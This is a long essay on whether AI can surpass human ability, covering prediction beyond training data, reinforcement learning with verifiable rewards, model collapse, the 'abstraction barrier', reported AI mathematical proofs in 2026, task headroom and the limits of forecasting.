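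A model trained on text up to 1601 could be asked to predict the next position of Mars in Brahe's journal. A model limited to Brahe's knowledge would make errors that a model using Kepler's laws would avoid. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it favours a model that represents planetary motion more accurately than Brahe did.

Many other texts have this property. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* points out that the internet contains games between chess engines, and that predicting their moves well requires superhuman chess even though people posted the games. Commenters on the essay add stock prices and the results sections of scientific papers. If scientists could reliably predict their results, they wouldn't need to run the experiments.

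None of this violates the data-processing inequality. Brahe's journals contained information about planetary motion that Brahe didn't know. So even if a model can't learn more than people put into their texts, it may still learn more than people know.

Training doesn't always find the deeper explanation. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics, perhaps because cruder rules predicted the data well enough. Finding deeper explanations also works less well as a way past the cap in the later stages of training, when people rate the model's answers, because a rater who can't tell a brilliant argument from a plausible mistake will reward both.

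### What computation can add

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero shows why information is a poor measure of ability. It taught itself to play from the rules, without any human games. By the data-processing inequality, the trained program contains essentially no more information about chess than the rules, which fit on a page, yet it plays far better than any person. The rules already determine the best move in every position, so a being with unlimited computing power would have nothing to learn from AlphaZero. People can learn a great deal from it because they can't work out all those moves themselves.

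Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information for learners with limited computing power. They consider all programs that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the possible data X. Among these, they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that a learner with this much time can find. For that program, the second term measures how much still looks random to the learner. A series of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can predict it as well as any longer one. An endlessly repeating pattern also has almost no epiplexity, and it has little randomness.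 Chess games have more epiplexity, because predicting them well takes a longer program.

Computation can create epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. A simple rule determines each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They ran three such rules for 48 steps from random starting rows, and trained language models to predict the outcome:

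- With rule 15, the models soon predicted the outcome as well as possible and had little to learn.
- With rule 30, they made no progress, because the outcome looked random to them.
- With rule 54, they kept improving as they trained, since this rule produces patterns that move and collide in regular ways.

The three rules are equally short and took the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 gave the models much structure to learn.

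Predicting data can also require abilities that producing it did not. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader has to reason from the clues to predict the murderer's name. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version of this by generating sequences from a random process and showing a model only some of the process's settings. The model learned to infer the missing settings from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the data made no such inferences.

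High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure a model learns is useful for any particular task. Computation also can't reveal a fact that is neither in the data nor implied by them. If existing records don't determine how a new drug affects the liver, a model can't deduce it, so the original argument is right about facts like this. People face the same limit until they run the experiment.

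### Learning from external checks

AlphaZero improved by repeating a cycle:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
2. A search program uses these estimates to look several moves ahead, which yields better moves than the network would choose alone.
3. The system plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
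4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the result of the game.

In Go, human data was useful for a time but didn't limit how strong AI could become. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games and beat the best players, and that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger still without them. AlphaGo Zero trained by playing against itself. Each cycle started with a better network, which also improved its search for good moves.

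The result of a chess game follows from the rules and the moves, so a system that learns from the result could in principle have worked it out for itself. But a laboratory experiment can supply a fact that nobody could have deduced from existing records.

Developers train language models with a related method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this gives models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what the base model could already do occasionally, an effect called "sharpening".

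The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models on the first attempt, but fewer when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 hard problems it had solved at least once, they found valid reasoning for 24 of them.

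Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain how training can get stuck in this way. A common method scores each attempt as

A = (r − r̄) / σ,

where r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average over the group of attempts, and σ is their standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, those two score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so the model learns to favour what worked. If all eight fail, every r equals the average, and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will have a success in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. AlphaZero didn't have this difficulty, because even when two terrible players meet, one of them often wins.

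Cai and colleagues used a teacher to get past this obstacle. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on the teacher's worked solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied the first successful solutions, so the checker alone didn't produce this gain.

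Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities without a teacher if the problems are only slightly too hard. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models on artificial problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic steps, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning on problems of this length made the models more reliable but didn't help them solve more of these problems when given 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps let the models solve problems they couldn't solve before, including some with 15 to 20 steps.

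*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports a similar result for a pretrained language model that had to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model needed at most 16 attempts to find valid short solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of problems combined into longer ones raised one model's accuracy from 40% to 69% on chains of three problems, which were longer than any it had trained on.

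Most of the latest tests on ordinary mathematics problems still point to sharpening:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved every one of them within 64 attempts.
- In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and its trained version solved 19.
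- *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found that training mostly helped models to finish their answers and succeed more consistently, and only rarely to solve problems that had been out of reach.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how few changes to a base model's output would reproduce the improvement from reinforcement learning. They let the base model write solutions to competition problems, but wherever its first choice of word or word fragment differed from the trained model's, they substituted the trained model's choice. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

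*Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that the dispute may have no single answer, because the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. This fits the evidence fairly well. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to improve existing abilities on familiar kinds of problem, but it can build new ones when a model has the component skills and succeeds often enough to learn from the results. Most of these experiments used small models, and *What Broke & Why* and *What Outcome RL Buys* both leave open whether much longer training would do more.

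Even if reinforcement learning only made models more reliable at what they could already do, AI wouldn't have to stop at human level. These experiments compare a trained model with its own base model, and nobody has shown that a base model can solve only problems that humans can. Yue and colleagues note that with astronomically many attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution, so the number of attempts matters in practice. If a model can find a new proof once in a million attempts, training that raises this to once in ten makes the ability useful. AI systems have already produced machine-checked proofs of problems that mathematicians had left open, so those solutions can't have been copied whole from human text.

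### Running out of human text

Reinforcement learning on language models still needs a good base model, and base models need text. Researchers often describe a model's prediction error with a formula that Finzi and colleagues also use:

L = E + (N/N₀)^(−α) + (D/D₀)^(−β).

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If developers run out of new text, D stops growing and the last term stops shrinking, however large they make the model. Researchers have found that β is roughly 0.3 for text, so ten times as much text would halve that term. According to the epiplexity estimates, the same increase would also let a model with ample computing power extract about five times as much structure.

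A shortage of text could therefore put a practical limit on this stage of training. The obvious response is to train models on text that other models wrote, but this risks model collapse. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that indiscriminate training on generated data makes the rarer parts of the original data disappear.

Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each new model learns from 1,000 sentences that the previous model generated. There is a 37% chance that none of those sentences mentions the disease. If so, the next model never learns about it and can't pass it on. Each generation loses a little more this way, and its errors enter the next generation's training data.

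Developers can avoid the worst of this by keeping the human text and adding generated text to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models don't collapse when generated data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic proof that a model can stop improving as its training data grow, even if only 0.1% of the data are generated. It also reports criticism that many predictions of catastrophe assume unrealistic training methods.

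Another remedy is to check the generated data and keep only what passes. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies this approach mathematically. AlphaZero trained entirely on its own games and kept improving, because the rules of chess determined the result of each game. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a data shortage fairly smoothly by letting AI systems generate their own experience in simulations and in the real world.

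This works best where checks are quick and reliable. Testing a program may take seconds, but a clinical trial takes years, and only human opinion can settle whether a novel is moving. For questions like the last, Assumption 1 of the Human-Bounded Intelligence theorem is nearly true, and human judgement could limit what a model learns. But if human opinion also determines which answers are correct, it isn't clear what surpassing human judgement would mean.

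## Whether AI can produce ideas that humanity lacked

Kepler found ellipses in Brahe's records, but he didn't have to invent them, because Greek geometers had studied them almost two thousand years earlier. Newton, however, had to invent a new concept of force and a new kind of mathematics for his physics.

A language model gets its concepts from human writing. Perhaps it can combine them in endless new ways but never form a concept that people lacked. AI would then be limited to ideas that can be built from human concepts.

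### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis the "abstraction barrier". They take it from a 2026 paper by their co-author Alexander Lerchner, whose own claim is more radical. He argues that computation alone can't discover a basic concept, because symbols mean something only when a being with experience connects them to the world. For example, a column of mercury has a height, a colour and a weight, and someone had to decide that the height was what mattered before anyone could calculate with temperatures.

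A weaker claim, limited to present systems, is that language models are very good at absorbing and recombining concepts that people have already put into symbols, but their superhuman results may come entirely from speed and memory. On this account, AI has been passing tests so quickly because people set the tests and knew how to check the answers, and progress beyond human knowledge would be much slower.

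*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that open-ended intelligence needs abstraction as well as composition. Composition joins ideas that a system already has, while abstraction turns a recurring pattern into a new building block, which makes new thoughts possible. The paper calls the lack of abstraction the "vocabulary gap".

In mathematics it is hard to separate combining known ideas from inventing new ones. One of the most important concepts in algebra, the group, is a set with an operation that combines any two members to give a member of the set. When several members are combined, the placing of brackets doesn't affect the result. One member leaves every other unchanged, and every member has a partner that undoes it. Whole numbers under addition are an example, and so are the rotations that turn a cube onto itself. Every part of this definition was familiar before anyone put the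 parts together, so if recombination doesn't count as invention, people have invented very few mathematical concepts. The achievement was to choose, from endless possible lists of conditions, one that turned out to describe a huge number of things that had looked unrelated. In mathematics, then, whether AI systems can cross the abstraction barrier depends on whether they can make choices like that.

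AlphaZero is one fairly good case of a machine producing ideas that humanity lacked. Earlier researchers had found traces of familiar ideas, such as king safety, in chess engines. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how Schut and colleagues searched inside AlphaZero in 2023 for chess concepts that human players didn't have but could learn. They succeeded in teaching some to four top grandmasters. AlphaZero trained without human games, so it can't have assembled these concepts from human ideas about strategy.

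Four players is a very small sample. AlphaZero also isn't a language model, so the case doesn't show that a system trained on human text would do the same. A defender of Lerchner's claim could also point out that people gave AlphaZero the board, the pieces and the rules, so it didn't have to form concepts such as "bishop" itself.

### A library that stops before Newton

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model learns from as much text as usual, but the text includes no science from Newton onward. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

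They are surely right, but partly because the model would lack the necessary observations. Nobody alive in 1680 would have passed this test either. Physicists needed more than two centuries to get from Newton's *Principia* (1687) to general relativity (1915), and they made crucial observations on the way. For example, astronomers established only in the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Nothing written before Newton contains such measurements, so a model could be brilliant at forming concepts and still have no reason to prefer Einstein's theory.

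Gravitation itself would be a fairer target, because by 1680 the necessary facts were in print. Kepler had found that the square of a planet's year, T², is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun, r³. Christiaan Huygens had published a rule for motion in a circle, which implies that a planet accelerates towards the centre at

a = 4π²r / T².

If the square of an orbit's period is proportional to the cube of its radius, then the acceleration is proportional to one over the radius squared, which is the inverse-square law. The Moon can be used to check this, because it is sixty times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree. If the same pull acts on both, the Moon's acceleration should be 3,600 times smaller than the apple's. An apple accelerates at 9.8 m/s², and dividing by 3,600 gives 0.0027 m/s². Calculating the Moon's acceleration from its distance and its orbital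 period of 27.3 days gives the same figure. The arithmetic is easy, but it was hard to come up with the idea that an apple and the Moon might obey the same law.

If a model took this step using only books available in 1680, that would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the thought experiment assumes a modern quantity of text and people before Newton left only a tiny fraction of that, so the model might have read too little. A success could also be misleading if the model read modern editions of old books, since a footnote could reveal the answer.

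A later cut-off would ease the shortage of text. Developers could, for instance, train a model on writing up to 1900 and see whether it arrived at special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. The language models that learned to predict orbits without applying Newton's mechanics are slight evidence for the barrier.

### What AI systems proved in 2026

Mathematics allows a test against real human groups, because whole research fields have spent decades on its famous problems.

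In mid-2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about when one can reverse a calculation built from polynomials. Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

In September 2026 OpenAI settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof of finite-time blow-up for the forced problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. "Blow-up" means that the smooth flow breaks down at a definite moment because a quantity such as speed grows without limit. The proof doesn't settle whether a fluid left to itself can do this, and it is not a theory of turbulence. According to a post on the blog feed Planet Musings,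 early rumours suggested that OpenAI had solved the equations themselves, which would have meant understanding turbulence.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of them. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and fourteen others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

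The most surprising result was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function. For large enough s, this function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to other values of s, including complex numbers. The places where it equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that the real part is always exactly 1/2. Until October, nobody could exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width within that range. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Since the zeros are symmetrical around 1/2, there are none below 1/8 either. The mathematician Tim Santens, one of many who sent comments to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered such a result "complete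 science fiction".

Six weeks later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The community that maintains Lean certified it the next day. There are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰. OpenAI's October theorem guarantees that the standard estimate of that count is off by at most about 10³⁵, and the full hypothesis lowers that bound to about 10²⁰.

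*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) presents a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle around, in every dimension. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) describes a result from 4 December, in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main results in both cases.

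People contributed very different amounts to these proofs. OpenAI attributes almost all of the 372 October results to a single AI agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000 on average. They suspect that the theorem about zeros above 7/8, which was an exception to OpenAI's standard procedure, took far more computing.

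Alpöge played a larger part in the Riemann proof. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) quotes the announcement's phrase "working with Claude", and Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled well ahead near the end. The most famous result is therefore evidence about an expert working with an AI system. The October results are better evidence about AI alone, though people still chose the problems. Outsiders can check the proofs much more easily than they can check how the model found them, since OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of them.

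### How many problems, and of what kind

Individual successes could be lucky. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, therefore ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. Thirty-two were solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous one-year record was four. The count dates from 2 December, too early to include the exotic spheres.

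Mentions in papers measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how deep or difficult it is. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by importance. Language models judged which problem in a pair mattered more, and a statistical model turned their judgements into a ranking. ProofAtlas warns that this is not an expert consensus. Leech and colleagues count proofs for 90 of the 500 problems in OpenAI's October release alone.

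djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share was similar in OpenAI's October release, at 78 of 372 results, or 21%. These figures suggest that AI does not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, which a fast machine can search for without any theory by trying many candidates. A single number can refute a claim about all numbers, but a proof has to deal with infinitely many cases at once.

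This makes it unlikely that brute-force search explains the record, but the share of counterexamples is only a rough guide to how much insight the proofs needed. Some general proofs are routine, while the exotic spheres are counterexamples that nobody could have found by trying shapes one after another.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, and the model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. The other 91% may only need more computing time, or they may need something the model can't do, and the failures alone don't show which.

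### A bound that experts thought final

One of the October results is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Software can use it to work out which notes are in a recording, for example. Computing the transform directly for n measurements takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n. For a million measurements, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

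OpenAI's model beat n log n for two problems. For one of them, nobody had improved on n log n in sixty years, except by constant factors. The other is multiplying two n-digit numbers, for which the previous best method takes about n log n steps. David Harvey, who helped find that method, noted in October 2026 that most experts had believed it to be the best possible.

At first the improvement was tiny. The new Fourier method takes about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, which for a million measurements would save much less than one step in 20 million. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use it in practice soon. But it showed that n log n wasn't the minimum, and in November OpenAI proved what the minimum is. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, December 2026) explains that about n√(log n) operations are enough, and that no method can use fewer, in the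 standard linear-circuit model, where every operation adds or rescales earlier values.

No one had proved that the old bound couldn't be beaten in this general setting. It looked final because many able people had failed to beat it. Most arguments for a ceiling on AI near human ability have the same weakness, because they rely on what people have failed to do or can't imagine doing. The new bound has a proof, so greater intelligence won't get below it under the same rules.

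This example also gives little support to people who expect AI to leave human achievements far behind. The experts were wrong to think the bound final, but the 1965 method was already close to the best possible. At a million measurements, log n is about 20 and √(log n) is about 4.5, so the method was within a factor of about 4.5 of the best possible, ignoring constant factors. At a trillion measurements, the factor is still only 6.3.

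### Why mathematics may be an easy case

A proof checker can quickly and reliably show whether a proof is correct, which helps developers train a model and helps everyone else trust the result. The Lean statement of the October theorem about the zeta function is nine lines long, so a sceptical reader can study those lines and let the computer check the other 199 pages. Nobody can check a new theory of ageing in this way, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about fields where only experiments or long debate can show whether an idea is right.

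Mathematics also starts with symbols, so a model that proves a theorem never has to decide which features of the world to name. Lerchner thinks computation can't take that step. The 2026 proofs therefore don't test the radical form of the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues think that getting past the barrier might require a system to form concepts directly from raw data and test them against the physical world.

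People also posed the famous problems. Before stating his hypothesis, Riemann had to see that the zeros of a function of complex numbers could determine the spacing of the primes. This was arguably a greater conceptual step than most of the work that followed, and none of the results above required an AI system to take such a step. Work in physics so far looks similar. Planet Musings mentions that Anthropic's models surprised experts by completing a nine-loop calculation in quantum field theory, but the post treats this as in a sense a mathematical problem, which on its own brought no fundamental insight into physics.

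People and machines have both failed to answer some famous questions. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, and specialists disagree about how long it will stay open. Aaronson wrote in November that a proof that P ≠ NP no longer felt far off, whereas Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), expects to see none in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

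Evidence of a ceiling at human level would have to be a set of hard problems that mathematicians kept solving without AI while AI systems, with plenty of computing power, kept failing. A problem that neither AI nor people can solve isn't such evidence.

### New concepts, or old ones used well

The AI proof that excluded zeros above 7/8 seems to be mostly a skilful combination of old ideas. It includes a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers by filtering out those with unwanted factors. But the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote one early verdict of "nothing much" on its originality.

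Yet specialists had thought the theorem out of reach. The number theorist Frank Calegari commented that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. If the verdict on the proof's originality is right, recombining known methods was enough to go beyond what the field had managed in more than 150 years. Present AI systems might therefore exceed humanity's collective capacity to prove theorems even if they can't form new concepts. The abstraction barrier implies a ceiling near human level only where people have already got nearly everything they can out of their existing concepts, which was clearly not the case in mathematics.

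Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his own tricks in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems he considers as far apart as problems can be. The trick replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative", and also repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If so, OpenAI's model worked much as mathematicians do, but it could draw on everyone's tricks at once.

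The October release also contains a better candidate for a new idea. In 1970 mathematicians completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They wanted to extend this result to fractions. The obvious plan was to find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, so that any question about whole numbers could be translated into one about fractions. Nobody found such a formula. The model's 62-page proof does not need one, and relies on two other new results from the same release. Getting around an obstacle that had stopped everyone else is at least close to what people usually mean by a new idea.

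A new concept shows its value when other mathematicians use it, and that can take decades. Évariste Galois used groups to study equations before his death in 1832, but his main work wasn't published until 1846, and groups took decades more to become a standard part of algebra. The famous AI proofs are less than six months old. Mathematicians have already followed up the October theorem about the zeta function, but using a theorem doesn't require adopting any concept from its proof. There is no clear example yet of mathematicians using a concept from an AI proof in their own work.

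The length of the proofs may be part of the reason. The Lean version of the Riemann proof was originally 17 million lines long. A version posted five days later has 76,000, still far more than most people will read. If it contained a concept as useful as the mathematical group, mathematicians might need years to notice. The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's chess concepts only because researchers searched for concepts that a person could learn.

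### Understanding as the goal

Many mathematicians think that counting solved problems misses the point of their subject. In a declaration published in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 Fields medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that famous problems mattered because a solution was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would discuss the solution, simplify it and connect it to other work, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. Solving the problem was "only a tool and proxy" for this understanding. Companies that mass-produce solutions may get them without the insight, and they leave nobody enough time to work out which ideas are new or who had them first.

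The mathematician David Bessis takes a similar view in *The fall of the theorem economy*. He quotes the late William Thurston, who saw the product of mathematics as "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis suggests that AI could destroy mathematics while barely touching it. He may mean that because the profession pays people for theorems, it could collapse even if AI never did the part that mathematicians value most.

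More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within five days, but others objected. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes two of these objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. For example, the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades. Doğan also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without improving at the rest of mathematics.

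The declaration is mainly about what mathematics is for, but one passage bears on how capable AI can become. The medallists write that without mathematicians to develop them, ideas conceived by AI "would never become fully alive". If this meant that AI systems can't build on their own ideas, mathematics could advance only as fast as people absorbed new results, and human collective capacity would limit it. The October release suggests that AI systems can build on their own ideas, at least over short periods. Four of its other papers cite the theorem that excludes zeros above 7/8, so the model was already using its own results before mathematicians had seen any of them.

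If the medallists mean only that people would no longer understand much of mathematics, that would be a loss for people, but AI could continue to advance. Aaronson thinks mathematicians who understood the clever new ideas in all 372 sets of results would find all sorts of uses for them, some practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave understanding to AI too.

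## How much room there is above human performance

How far AI can surpass people depends on the task as well as on the AI. A task's headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Where headroom is small, AI will stay near human level however capable it becomes. Computing the Fourier transform had little headroom because the 1965 method was already close to the best possible, while number theory evidently had a lot.

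Noughts and crosses leaves no room above human performance. It has fewer than 6,000 legal positions, and anyone can learn never to lose. Two players who make no mistakes always draw, so a superintelligence would draw every game against a careful ten-year-old.

### Chess and Go

Chess has plenty of headroom. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts the best chess engine of 2024 at 3643 on the Elo rating scale. The highest rating any person had reached was 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player who is d rating points ahead should average

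1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game. For d = 761 this is 0.988, so Carlsen at his peak could expect about one point from a hundred games, perhaps as two draws. Engines and people have separate rating lists, which makes the figure rough, but nobody doubts who would win.

The gap between engines and perfect play is much harder to estimate, because nobody has solved chess. Computers have worked out perfect play for positions with seven pieces or fewer, and some of these take more than 500 moves to win. From the normal starting position, though, engines may have little left to gain. The best ones draw with each other so often that tournament organisers make them start from lopsided positions. Suppose a perfect player won one game in ten against the best engine and drew the rest. It would score 55%, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 Elo points. If that guess is about right, the best human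 is roughly 800 points below perfect play, and engines have closed nearly all of that gap.

A system can be far better than any person at a task and still have obvious faults. Go programs have beaten top professionals even after giving them two extra stones at the start, a large handicap at that level. But these programs are clearly not close to perfect. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program with a trick that another program had discovered.

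### Why most tasks may be unlike chess

Narayanan and Kapoor think chess gives people the wrong idea about the rest of life. Narayanan's slides for a talk on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay divide the limits on human ability into three kinds, with an example of each:

- **Computational limits**, as in chess. People can't examine enough positions.
- **Intrinsic limits**, as in writing. The slides don't elaborate, but the idea is presumably that the best prose is already about as good as prose can be.
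- **Knowledge limits**, as in medical research. Nobody knows enough about the body, and thinking harder is no substitute for finding out.

The thesis is that "most tasks aren't like chess". On this view, AI can far outperform people at tasks where computation limits human performance, but such tasks are rare. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that few jobs need fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. Where a job does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

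Only an intrinsic limit means a lack of headroom. Medicine is limited by knowledge, so improving it requires new data, but it has enormous headroom because people still die of thousands of diseases. It is also easy to misclassify a task. Finding a protein's shape looked like a knowledge-limited task for decades, because biologists had to do it by experiment, which could take years. In a regular contest for programs that predict these shapes, the best entries scored around 40 out of 100 on the hardest proteins until 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored 87 in 2020, after training on protein sequences and shapes that were mostly in public databases already. Much of the knowledge that seemed to be missing was in that data, but people couldn't extract it.

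Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for making predictions that could prove their thesis wrong. In their predictions about geopolitical forecasting and persuasion, they assume that trained people are already near the irreducible error.

### The error no forecaster can avoid

A standard measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

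p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The forecaster controls only the second term. The first, p(1 − p), is the irreducible error, and it remains even if the forecast is exactly right.

If an event has a true probability of 0.7, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and expects a score of 0.21. Someone who says 0.6 expects 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 0.5 expects 0.25. The perfect forecaster's score therefore comes from chance, and being wrong by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score.

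Such a small difference is also hard to detect. On questions like this one, the gap between the two forecasters' scores varies by about 0.09 from one question to the next, so detecting a true gap of 0.01 at two standard errors takes roughly 340 questions. Most contests between people and AI systems have had far fewer.

We can't tell from real scores how much error is irreducible, because nobody knows the true probabilities. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the language model GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025 on ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had 0.081. The irreducible error on those questions is presumably no higher than about 0.081, but it could be 0.08 or 0.03. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that we can only rank forecasters against each other.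 A perfect record on trivial questions, such as whether the sun will rise, isn't evidence of skill.

To find out how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable, the most we can do is find someone who does better with the same information. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) makes this comparison for predictions about AI research. People given the same packets of evidence as GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 0.65 on predicting when an advance would happen, while GPT-4o scored 0.54. So part of GPT-4o's error was avoidable, but the comparison can't show how much of the people's error was.

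### Chaos

In some systems a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. Suppose the error doubles every τ days, that it starts at ε, and that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. The forecast then lasts for

T = τ × log₂(Δ/ε)

days. Because of the logarithm, better instruments extend the forecast very slowly.

For example, suppose errors in a weather model double every two days, thermometers are accurate to 0.1 degrees, and a forecast that is off by 3.2 degrees is useless. The error has to double five times to get from 0.1 to 3.2, so forecasts are useful for ten days. Thermometers ten times as accurate would add less than a week. A two-month forecast would need thermometers about 34 million times as accurate. Forecasting the real atmosphere may be even harder, because errors in its smallest eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms.

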